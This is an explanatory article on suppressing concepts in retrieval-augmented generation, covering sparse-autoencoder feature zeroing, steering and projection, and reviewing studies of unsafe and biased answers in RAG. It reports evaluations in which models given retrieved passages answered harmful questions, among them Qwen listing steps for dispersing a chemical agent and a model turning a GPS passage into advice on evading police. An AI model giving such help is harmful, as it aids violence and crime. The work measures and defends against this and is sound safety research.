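# Suppressing concepts at inference time to filter biased and unsafe content in retrieval-augmented generation

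## Retrieval-augmented generation and the idea of suppressing a concept

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) connects a language model to a collection of documents. A retriever finds passages in the collection that relate to a question, and the language model, called the generator, then writes an answer with those passages in its prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge it did not acquire in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

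A large collection of outside text will usually hold some prejudiced or dangerous passages, and a retriever can return them because it ranks passages only by how closely they relate to the question. One possible remedy is concept suppression. Retrievers and generators both represent text as vectors (lists of numbers), and concept suppression edits such a vector at run time so that a chosen concept has less effect on what the system retrieves or writes. Most published experiments test a single stage of the system, and a filter that works from query to answer is still largely a proposal.

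### One query through the pipeline

A city housing office might run a RAG assistant over local newspapers and residents' forums. A user might ask it which districts a family with small children should avoid. In the forum posts, some residents cite traffic and air quality, and others blame an ethnic group.

Before a user asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into passages and runs each one through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into one vector. That vector is the passage's embedding, and the stored embeddings of all passages make up the index. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages, which gave them 21 million embeddings.

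At run time an encoder turns the question into an embedding of the same length. Write $q$ for the query's embedding, $u_j$ for the embedding of passage $j$, and $d$ for the number of entries in each. The retriever scores a passage by the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$s_j = q^\top u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i\,u_{j,i}$$

If all the vectors have length 1, this score is the cosine of the angle between them, so a high score means that the query and passage vectors point in nearly the same direction. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which introduced the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, uses the inner product because it was simpler than other measures that performed about as well.

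The retriever returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues trained with $k$ set to 5 or 10. Current systems often fetch more and then narrow the list. A sample pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retrieves 200 candidates, reorders them with a second model (a reranker) and passes on the best eight. The system then joins the question and the remaining passages into one prompt. The generator reads the prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector, called an activation, at each layer of the network and each token position. It then uses the final layer's activation at the last position to compute the next token of the answer.

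In the housing example, the hostile posts have a good chance of reaching the prompt because they discuss districts, families and what to avoid. Each passage gets a single score, which does not measure hostility separately. Agentic systems, in which the model decides when and what to search, go through the same stages, often several times for one question.

### Where a concept could be suppressed

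There are four places along this route where an operator could intervene, and they differ a good deal in the access they need.

| Place | What the intervention changes | Access it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query embedding | The vector that goes to the index for one query | The vector on its way from encoder to index |
| Document embeddings | The stored vectors that every query meets | Write access to the index and a pass over all of it |
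| List of retrieved passages | Which passages reach the prompt, and in what order | The passages' text, or labels on the documents |
| Generator activations | How the generator processes the prompt and writes | The generator's internals while it runs |

Of these options, editing the query embedding changes the system least. The method in *C²U in RAG* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rotates the query's embedding slightly away from an unwanted topic and leaves the encoder, the index and the generator unchanged. The operator can apply the edit for some users and not others. Editing the stored embeddings affects every user at once, so a system that needs both behaviours has to keep two versions of the index.

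Filtering the retrieved list doesn't require vectors, and Tang and colleagues note that an operator can add reranking and pruning to an existing system. But filtering requires a way to identify the bad passages. Duan and colleagues test a filter that can look up whether a document contains the unwanted concept. They class it separately from their own method, which is given only some examples of the concept.

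The generator's activations are the hardest to reach. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits a model's activations through forward hooks, functions that intercept the vectors a layer produces and pass changed ones to the next layer. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but a customer who only exchanges text with a hosted model generally cannot. Putting passages into the prompt, by contrast, works with any model.

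Where an edit is made also limits what it can achieve. Changing the query does not affect prejudice that the generator learned in training. An edit inside the generator leaves the offending passage in the prompt and in any list of sources shown to the user.

### Why a concept might be a direction

All the vector edits assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the classic example from word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "women" from that for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". The shared difference looks like a direction for gender. Linear probes also support this idea. A probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, and if it can tell French text from English, its weights are a direction for that distinction.

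Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version, in which a vector $h$ inside the network is a sum of concept vectors, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m$. If this were exactly true, you could remove a concept by subtracting its vector from $h$.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that next-token prediction and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, together favour linear representations. Experiments on LLaMA-2 confirmed some of the mathematical model's predictions. The argument covers generators, but retrievers usually learn a different task, which is to score a question higher with its own passage than with others. The result therefore does not carry over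 to retriever embeddings without further work.

The linear representation hypothesis is also unsettled. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, lists it among open questions, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For a filter, it is therefore sensible to test whether each concept has a direction instead of assuming that it does.

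Removing one concept may also weaken others. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, and language has far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the starting point of *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026), networks therefore represent many concepts with overlapping directions. If so, removing one concept also removes a little of those that overlap with it.

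### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a large learned set. Let $x$ be a vector with $d$ entries, either an embedding or an activation, and let $n$ be the number of directions in the set, normally much larger than $d$. The encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big)$$

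Here $b$ is a learned offset with $d$ entries, and $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, so that each row yields one number for how well $x$ matches one direction. TopK keeps the $k$ largest of these $n$ numbers and sets the rest to zero. (This $k$ has nothing to do with the number of passages.) The result $z$ has $n$ entries, of which at most $k$ differ from zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

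$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,w_i$$

$W_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned matrix with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, $w_i$ is its $i$-th column, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each $w_i$ together with its strength $z_i$ is a feature. The SAEs of *Llama Scope* (2024), a public set for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, keep every $w_i$ at length 1, so that $w_i$ carries only the direction and $z_i$ only the strength. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the reconstruction loss small over a great many vectors:

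$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

The TopK rule comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adopted it for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), replacing an older penalty on the size of $z$ that had the side effect of shrinking every strength towards zero. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. Shin and Kim's SAE is far smaller. It takes embeddings of 1,024 entries and has 12,288 features, 32 of which are active for any one sentence.

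Training finds whatever directions help to rebuild the vectors, because the loss does not refer to concepts. A person or a language model labels a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. An operator who wants to suppress hostility towards an ethnic group therefore has to hope that one or a few of the features match that concept.

The plain loss also treats each vector separately, but retrieval depends on how queries relate to documents. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) therefore adds a second term that penalises the SAE when the reconstructed embeddings match queries to documents differently from the original embeddings.

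### Three ways to edit a vector

The first edit uses an SAE. The operator picks a feature $j$ and sets its strength to a fixed value $c$, leaving the others alone:

$$z'_j = c, \qquad z'_i = z_i \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

This is clamping, and with $c = 0$ it is zeroing. The decoder then turns $z'$ back into a vector.

The second edit adds a steering vector $v$, a direction for the concept, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$:

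$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the concept. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it.

The third edit projects the direction out. With $v$ scaled to length 1,

$$x' = x - (v^\top x)\,v$$

The number $v^\top x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $v$, and the formula removes that component. Linear concept erasure algorithms such as INLP and LEACE build on this by fitting the projection to labelled examples.

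A toy version of the housing query shows how projection and steering differ. Suppose that embeddings have two entries, the first for living conditions and the second for hostility to the group. The query is $(0.8, 0.6)$, because asking what to avoid already moves it towards the hostile posts. A hostile post at $(0.6, 0.8)$ scores 0.96, and an air-quality report at $(1, 0)$ scores 0.80. Projecting out the second entry turns the query into $(0.8, 0)$, which lowers the post's score to 0.48 and leaves the report's at 0.80, so the report now ranks first. Steering with $\alpha = -0.3$ gives $(0.8, 0.3)$ and also ranks the report first, at 0.80 against 0.72. But if the query is $(1, 0)$, with no hostile component, projection leaves it unchanged while steering still moves it to $(1, -0.3)$.

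Projection has another convenient property. Since $(q - (v^\top q)v)^\top u = q^\top (u - (v^\top u)v)$, projecting the query gives the same scores as projecting every document, and the index can stay as it is. (This breaks down if the operator rescales the documents to length 1 after projecting them.)

Setting $z_j$ to zero removes $z_j w_j$, the part of the vector that the encoder assigns to the feature. If other active features overlap with $w_j$, the vector still has a component along $w_j$.

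Sun and colleagues compared feature zeroing with subtracting a mean difference, though not in RAG. They suppressed the concept of Markdown formatting in reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. Before any edit, average accuracy on six models was between 66.5 and 70.5 per cent. Subtraction lowered it to between 47.6 and 59.5 per cent, while zeroing ten features left it between 68.1 and 71.5 per cent. They attribute the drop to entanglement, meaning that the averaged difference also contained signals about the quality of the content. That is plausible, but they subtracted the whole difference without scaling it down by a factor $\alpha$, and a smaller subtraction might have reduced accuracy less.

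### The reconstruction residual

An SAE never rebuilds its input perfectly. The part it misses is the reconstruction residual, $r = x - \hat{x}$, and an operator who clamps a feature has to decide what to do with it. Decoding the edited features alone gives

$$x'_{\text{decoded}} = \hat{x} + (c - z_j)\,w_j$$

Adding the residual back gives

$$x'_{\text{restored}} = \hat{x} + (c - z_j)\,w_j + r = x + (c - z_j)\,w_j$$

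The two results differ by exactly $r$, which matters most when the concept is absent. If $z_j$ is already zero, zeroing it leaves the restored version equal to the original vector. The decoded version is $\hat{x}$, so every query loses whatever the SAE did not capture, including queries unrelated to the concept.

Shin and Kim's sparse autoencoder (SAE) accounts for 92.6 per cent of the variance in their embeddings, but even small errors can change which passages are retrieved. In one of their examples, the first and fifth results differ in similarity by only 0.005. Kang and colleagues measured the effect of reconstruction on retrieval without editing any concept. They used mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the first relevant passage. On MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, it fell from 0.3605 with the original embeddings to 0.3455 with reconstructions from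 128 active features, and to 0.2984 with 32, a loss of about a sixth. The loss can be larger in generators. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

Shin and Kim nevertheless decode the edited features alone, and their formula for the edited query also drops the offset $b$, which their ordinary reconstruction includes. Sun and colleagues also decode the edited features alone, arguing that this keeps the edited vector within the range of vectors the SAE has learned to represent. They had to limit their edits to the first ten layers because the reconstruction error rose by orders of magnitude in later layers. Duan and colleagues use a learned set of directions that is not quite an SAE. They instead add only the difference between the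 edited and unedited versions to the original query, so a query far from the concept is unchanged.

Restoring the residual looks like the better default for a filter that should leave most queries unchanged. But if the SAE has captured only part of a concept, the rest is in $r$, and adding $r$ back returns it to the vector.

### The proposal and its alternatives

Shin and Kim show that zeroing a labelled feature in a query changes which Wikipedia sentences a retriever returns. In the closing paragraph of their paper, they name as their main next step building this into RAG pipelines to "dynamically filter biased or unsafe concepts at inference time". Two years earlier, Kang and colleagues had listed safety among the possible uses of control over a retriever. Shin and Kim's demonstrations covered topics such as bridges and jumping, and did not include a generator. Using their method as a safety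 filter therefore assumes that bias and danger are represented as features, as bridges are, and that changing the retrieved list also changes the answer.

Operators have older tools for the same job. Deleting a document ensures that no query can retrieve it, but Duan and colleagues point out that this can also remove useful content. The forum post that insults a group may also be the only one to mention the broken playground. Output moderation checks the finished answer and blocks it if necessary, but the passage can still reach the prompt. Retraining the retriever or the generator requires access to the weights and a new run for every change of policy. Retraining the document encoder also means recomputing the index, which is why Lewis and colleagues kept their encoder fixed. Concept suppression is easier to apply and reverse than retraining, and it can keep the rest of a document available.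 It is less certain than deletion, however, because the passage stays in the index and a differently worded question may still retrieve it.

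## How unsafe and biased content gets from documents into answers

In the housing example, the retriever may return a hostile forum post, which the generator then repeats. But the generator also learned prejudice and dangerous instructions in training, and a harmless passage on a related subject may be enough to make it reproduce them. A filter on the passages can stop the hostile post but not what the generator adds, so its value depends on how much of the unwanted content comes from the passages. Researchers disagree about that share, and for bias the two sources also interact.

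### Unsafe answers from safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models, with and without retrieval. The questions came from nine existing datasets and covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to tailored financial advice. The retriever searched a June 2024 copy of English Wikipedia, cut into about 20 million passages, in which nobody had planted anything harmful. It used BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, not by embeddings. With retrieval, each model received the top five passages and was told to answer only from them. Without retrieval, it was told to use only its own knowledge. Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers.

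Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that refuses nearly all such questions without retrieval, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

An and colleagues checked whether unsafe passages could explain the unsafe answers. They used Llama Guard 2 and a larger Llama model to screen each passage for unsafe answers, counted a passage as unsafe only if both models flagged it, and then corrected false alarms by hand. Only 5.3 per cent of the five-passage sets contained an unsafe passage. With the other 94.7 per cent, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9 per cent of the time.

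| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents made an unsafe answer from Llama-3-8B four times as likely as safe ones did, but they were rare. The share of its unsafe answers that came from safe documents is

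$$\frac{0.947 \times 0.079}{0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315} \approx 0.818$$

or 81.8 per cent, which leaves 18.2 per cent for the unsafe ones.

The effect varies a lot between models. Claude-3.5-Sonnet hardly changed. Gemma-7B looks safer with retrieval mostly because it was bad at the task. When given passages that contained the answer to a harmless question, it answered correctly only 42.5 per cent of the time and refused 22.2 per cent of the time. All eleven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

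An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a passage about police tracking cars with GPS into advice on using GPS to escape the police. In other cases it added material from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the passages. They suspect that safety training, which mostly teaches a model to refuse bare questions, carries over poorly to summarising sources. They based this explanation on examples and did not count how often each pattern occurred. They also found that a single passage could change a model's behaviour and that more passages tended to make it worse.

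Both patterns are difficult to filter. The GPS passage is ordinary encyclopedia text, with nothing in it that would lead a filter for dangerous content to remove it.

### A test with fixed documents

Because An and colleagues used a live retriever, they could not control what each question brought back. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, skip the retriever and hand the generator fixed documents, so their results concern the generator alone. They put every question under four conditions:

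- no documents at all;
- a Wikipedia article that contains the answer;
- on-topic articles that do not contain the answer;
- random articles on safe subjects.

For a question about building a bomb that can defeat armoured police vehicles, the on-topic articles included "Blast wall" and the random ones "Arboretum".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles. Nearly a third of the full set of 987 questions were about explosives, so the experiments used a balanced set of 346, with at most 20 in each of 20 categories of harm. A separate model then checked the documents and judged that the on-topic articles answered none of the 346 questions, while the answer-bearing articles answered 200 fully and 146 partly. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question under each condition, which gave 6,920 responses.

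The table gives the percentage of these harmful questions that were answered accurately, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with a reference answer and counted it as accurate if it conveyed at least one of the specific items or a workable procedure.

| Model | No retrieval | Document with the answer | On-topic documents | Random documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
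| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A document with the answer raised accuracy sharply in every model. Documents that were merely on topic lowered accuracy in three models and raised it by about two points or less in Phi and Qwen. With random documents, accuracy fell almost to zero.

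The low figures on the right are partly due to documents that lacked the requested information. As in the earlier study, the models had instructions to answer only from the documents, and in many refusals the models said only that the information was missing. For example, when Phi had no documents, it refused on ethical grounds to answer a question about causing fatal car accidents. When it had articles on gardening, it replied only that they did not cover the topic. Both replies are safe, but the second gives little reason to think that Phi would refuse if a document contained the answer.

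Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured harmfulness separately from accuracy. Three safety classifiers (LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) read each response, and a response counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. Harmfulness rates were lower than accuracy rates. Some accurate answers described historical events or nonviolent crimes, which the classifiers tended not to flag, and others included a remark that the information was for education only. The classifiers also disagreed. LlamaGuard flagged 24.0 per cent of the responses about cyberattacks, while ShieldGemma flagged 4.2 per cent. Absolute rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, although the differences between conditions in this study looked similar with all three classifiers.

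For all five models, responses were again judged harmful most often with the document that contained the answer, and least often with random documents. With on-topic documents, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral dropped to about what they were without retrieval, or lower. Phi's rate stayed slightly above its rate without retrieval, which was very low.

Only Qwen gave clearly more harmful answers with retrieval than without it. Without retrieval, it refused outright to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. When given on-topic documents, it noted that they lacked the details but then listed the steps to consider. This change barely affects the scores in the accuracy table because such general advice does not match the reference answer.

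### Do safe documents cause harm?

In both studies, a document containing the harmful answer made a harmful response much more likely, and a model's safety without retrieval did not reliably predict its safety with documents. An and colleagues found that the models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same with retrieval. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Phi and Llama kept the top two places, but Qwen went from third safest without retrieval to least safe when given documents that were on topic or contained the answer.

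Safe documents made most models less safe in the first study, but clearly did so for only one model in five in the second. The difference was largest for Llama, where two closely related versions gave opposite results.

Differences in the questions probably explain some of the gap. An and colleagues included requests to write something, such as a speech promoting climate change denial, which a model can fulfil with material from almost any passage on the subject. RAG-Safety-Bench leaves out such requests, along with legal, medical and other specialised advice. The studies also define "safe" differently. An and colleagues counted a passage as safe unless two judges both found an unsafe answer in it, so some of their safe passages may have contained useful fragments. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if the judge found that its on-topic documents did not even partly answer it.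 Running both sets of questions on the same models with the same judge would show how much these differences matter.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page from 1 (opposes the requested behaviour) to 5 (enables it). Eight models fetched a page with a tool and responded to the request using its content. Even pages that argued against the behaviour or warned of its risks raised harmful compliance, by an average of 25 per cent compared with no retrieval. They conclude that the harmful content came from the model, not the page.

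This figure deserves somewhat less weight for RAG. Four of the eight models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family, in which RAG-Safety-Bench also found the effect. Ordinary RAG pastes text into the prompt, which produced less harmful answers than fetching the same page with a tool (2.47 against 2.66 on a five-point scale, averaged over all pages). A page can also oppose a practice while describing it in some detail, so a low rating does not rule out that the page helped.

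*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) attributes the decline in safety mainly to the presence of retrieved context, regardless of its accuracy or the depth of the search. The random documents in RAG-Safety-Bench are evidence against the simplest version of this claim, since they added plenty of text but led to the safest answers. The subject of the documents seems to matter, and some models are much more sensitive to it than others.

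### How biases in the parts combine

Bias can be harder to trace to a passage, because every passage and every answer may be correct. If a system names a man each time someone asks for a famous athlete, no single answer is false, but the answers as a group are biased toward men. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of bias across the whole pipeline from query to answer.

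They measured it with one number for every part of the system. For a set $S$ of documents or answers and two opposed groups,

$$b = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\big(b_1(x) - b_2(x)\big)$$

where $b_1(x)$ is 1 if $x$ relates to the first group and 0 otherwise, and $b_2(x)$ does the same for the second. In the gender test the groups are women and men, so $b$ runs from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). In the political test −1 means all liberal and 1 all conservative.

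The retriever's bias $E_b$ is the value of $b$ for the top-ranked documents. It includes the bias of the collection, since the retriever can return only documents from that collection. The generator's bias $L_b$ is the value of $b$ for its answers without retrieved documents, and the system's bias $R_b$ is the value of $b$ for its answers with retrieved documents.

The biases of the retriever, the document collection and the generator can conflict. If someone asks for a famous singer, a retriever biased towards men is more likely to return a document on Michael Jackson, while a collection with more documents about women makes one on Whitney Houston more likely. The generator may add its own bias.

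The gender test had 145 questions of this sort, each with both male and female correct answers. The political test had 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative statement to choose from. Kim and colleagues tested six generators, four of which are shown in the table, and gave each one only the top document. Their retriever, GTE-base, scored −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics.

| Generator | Gender, alone | Gender, with retrieval | Politics, alone | Politics, with retrieval |
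| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.81 | −0.52 |

Retrieval made the Llama and Mistral models less liberal but left their gender bias about the same or slightly worse. Llama 8B with retrieval leaned further towards men than either the generator or the retriever alone, so the system's bias is not an average of the two.

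To find out how the parts combine, Kim and colleagues trained 60 versions of the retriever for each test. The training rewarded the retriever for returning documents about women, or with conservative views, and penalised it for returning the opposite. They then connected 20 versions, spread over the whole range of bias, to each generator. The system's bias rose roughly in a straight line with the retriever's:

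$$R_b = s \cdot E_b + L_b + \epsilon$$

The slope $s$ measures how sensitive the generator is to the retriever's bias. At $s = 0$ the generator's answers do not depend on that bias, and at $s = 1$ they follow it fully. The last term, $\epsilon$, covers everything else, such as the quality and relevance of the documents.

Two results for Llama 8B give a rough estimate of these terms. Its political bias was −0.50 with the original retriever, where $E_b = -0.43$, and zero at $E_b = 0.40$. A line through these points has a slope of about 0.6 and passes through −0.24 at $E_b = 0$. The generator's own bias was −0.85, so $\epsilon$ is about 0.61, which is a large offset and not just noise. An operator therefore can't work out the system's bias from the biases of its parts, and has to measure the line for the generator in use.

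Bringing the system's bias to zero usually required a retriever biased in the opposite direction from the generator. For Llama 405B, the retriever needed a bias of 0.32 on gender but only 0.04 on politics, while Mistral needed 0.53 on politics. A retriever with 109 million parameters could thus offset the bias of a generator with 405 billion. But Qwen 2 7B had such a strong political bias, and such low sensitivity to the retriever's bias, that no version of the retriever brought the system to zero.

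The loss in search quality was small. On a standard measure of the top result's relevance, the original retriever scored 0.526. The versions that brought the system's bias to zero scored 0.519 to 0.528 for gender and 0.481 to 0.526 for politics.

This method retrains the retriever for each change of policy, so it is not a run-time edit. Kim and colleagues also tried editing the query, by multiplying the part of its embedding that lay along the embedding of the word "female". This strengthens a concept instead of suppressing it. The edit shifted the system's bias much as retraining did, but the relevance score on the gender test fell to 0.419 or lower.

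Kim and colleagues established the straight-line relationship for a single retrieved document, as *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. That paper models how bias depends on a passage's position in a longer list. The political scores for documents are also noisy. GPT-4o-mini assigned them, and on a small sample it agreed with human annotators 60 per cent of the time, though the annotators agreed with one another only 64 per cent of the time.

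It is also unclear whether retrieval increases or reduces bias overall. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) reports that standard RAG generally reduces social bias across more than 13 types of bias, whereas *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* reports that bias gets worse. Kim and colleagues count how often each group appears, while many bias benchmarks measure stereotyping, and a system could improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

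### How far a filter on the passages could go

These results allow a rough estimate of what a perfect passage filter would achieve. In the Wikipedia experiment, replacing every unsafe set of documents with a safe one would lower Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 9.2 to about 7.9 per cent, assuming those questions then got unsafe answers at the same rate as the rest. The rate without retrieval was 0.3 per cent, so most of the increase seen with retrieval would remain.

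The estimate from RAG-Safety-Bench is much more favourable to filtering. A perfect filter would in effect replace the document that contains the answer with on-topic documents that don't contain it, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on harmful questions would drop from 41.3 to 4.3 per cent. The estimates differ partly because every question in RAG-Safety-Bench has a document that contains its answer by design, while in the Wikipedia experiment only about one question in 19 retrieved anything unsafe. A passage filter helps more when the collection is full of dangerous detail than when it is an encyclopedia.

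Even a perfect filter of this kind would not stop a model like Qwen from producing harmful content when given on-topic documents. The filter could remove the whole topic, since random documents gave the safest answers, but it would then also remove what a chemistry student or a safety officer needs. Preventing the generator from supplying harmful material itself requires editing its activations, changing how it uses passages, or checking the finished answer.

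Suppression in the retriever has a similar limit for bias. Suppressing gender could make the retriever indifferent to gender, but $E_b$ would fall to zero only if the relevant documents were balanced. Even with $E_b$ at zero, a line through the two known points for Llama 405B puts the system's gender bias at about −0.36, a clear lean towards men. The same calculation for politics gives −0.04, which is close to neutral. Suppression in the retriever might therefore be enough for political bias but not for gender bias in the same generator. Where it isn't enough, the operator has to edit the generator too, or use a retriever biased in the opposite direction.

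## Switching off sparse-autoencoder features in the retriever

The method that Shin and Kim propose edits only the query. It has five steps:

1. Encode a large body of text with the retriever's encoder and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Label each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly.
3. When a query arrives, compute its features and set the unwanted one to zero.
4. Decode the remaining features into an ordinary embedding.
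5. Search the index with that embedding.

Steps 1 and 2 happen once, before anyone uses the system. For training, Shin and Kim took 3.8 million sentences from Wikipedia's "good" and "featured" articles and encoded them with E5-large, an open embedding model. To label a feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini the sentences in which the feature was strongest and asked for a label of three or four words, or "Unlabelable" if the sentences had no common theme.

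The SAE's training data and the way its features were labelled both limit what an operator can suppress. Carefully edited encyclopedia articles contain little hostile writing, so an SAE trained on them may lack a feature for hostility. Shin and Kim also labelled only features whose directions overlap little with the rest, so a feature for hostility could exist without a label.

### Two features and two documents

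One of Shin and Kim's test queries concerns a bridge whose construction was delayed. Suppose that embeddings have only two entries and that the SAE has two features at right angles, $w_1 = (1, 0)$ for bridges and $w_2 = (0, 1)$ for delays. The query is $q = (0.8, 0.6)$. Document A, mostly about bridges, is $(0.96, 0.28)$, and document B, mostly about delays, is $(0.28, 0.96)$. The retriever computes

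$$q^\top A = 0.8 \times 0.96 + 0.6 \times 0.28 = 0.936$$

$$q^\top B = 0.8 \times 0.28 + 0.6 \times 0.96 = 0.80$$

and ranks A first. Zeroing the bridge feature turns the query into $(0, 0.6)$, which becomes $(0, 1)$ when rescaled to length 1. A now scores 0.28 and B scores 0.96, so the order reverses. A keeps a score of 0.28 because it is partly about delays.

Features at right angles are a convenient assumption. Tilt the delay feature slightly towards bridges, so that $w_2 = (0.3, 0.954)$. To rebuild the same query, the SAE now needs a strength of 0.611 for bridges and 0.629 for delays:

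$$0.611\,(1, 0) + 0.629\,(0.3, 0.954) \approx (0.8, 0.6)$$

Zeroing the bridge feature removes 0.611 of the query's 0.8 along the bridge direction. The other 0.189 comes from the delay feature, so it stays. After rescaling, the query is $(0.3, 0.954)$, and A scores 0.555, about twice its score before the tilt. B still scores highest, at 1.00, but in a large index A could now outrank many documents unrelated to bridges.

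Projecting out $w_1$ would remove the whole 0.8, but it would also remove the part of the delay feature that points towards bridges. When features overlap, an operator has to choose between leaving some of the concept in place and distorting the features that overlap with it.

In Shin and Kim's SAE, the average absolute cosine between two features is 0.041, which they take as a sign that the features are independent. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025, so the learned features overlap somewhat more than chance. The average over all pairs is also weak evidence about the overlap that matters here, between the target feature and the other features active in the same query. Those features are often related in meaning, as bridges and construction are, and may overlap much more.

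### The cost of decoding

Step 4 replaces the query with a reconstruction, which costs some accuracy even if the operator zeroes nothing. The term that Kang and colleagues add to the SAE's loss to limit this cost is a contrastive loss. For each training query $q$ they sampled a set $D$ of 16 relevant documents and turned the retrieval scores into probabilities:

$$P(q, d) = \frac{e^{q^\top d}}{\sum_{d' \in D} e^{q^\top d'}}$$

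They computed the same probabilities from the reconstructions $\hat{q}$ and $\hat{d}$ and added a penalty for the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLD}} = \sum_q \sum_{d \in D} P(q, d)\,\log\frac{P(q, d)}{P(\hat{q}, \hat{d})}$$

The penalty is zero if the reconstructions give each document the same probability as the originals do. To test its effect, Kang and colleagues trained a second SAE without it. When they ranked passages directly by their SAE features, mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO was 0.3306 with the penalty and 0.2760 without it.

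Some loss remains even with the penalty, and its size depends on the number of active features. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) reports a similar test on SimLM, another retriever, without a contrastive loss. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank over the top ten results for searches with reconstructed embeddings.

| Study | Retriever and test | Original | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
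| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues | BGE, MS MARCO | 0.3605 | 0.2984 | 0.3194 | 0.3455 |
| Kang and colleagues | BGE, BEIR | 0.3699 | 0.2549 | 0.2913 | 0.3407 |
| Kang and colleagues | MiniCPM, MS MARCO | 0.3770 | 0.3128 | 0.3397 | 0.3535 |
| Park and colleagues | SimLM, MS MARCO | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.347 | 0.371 |

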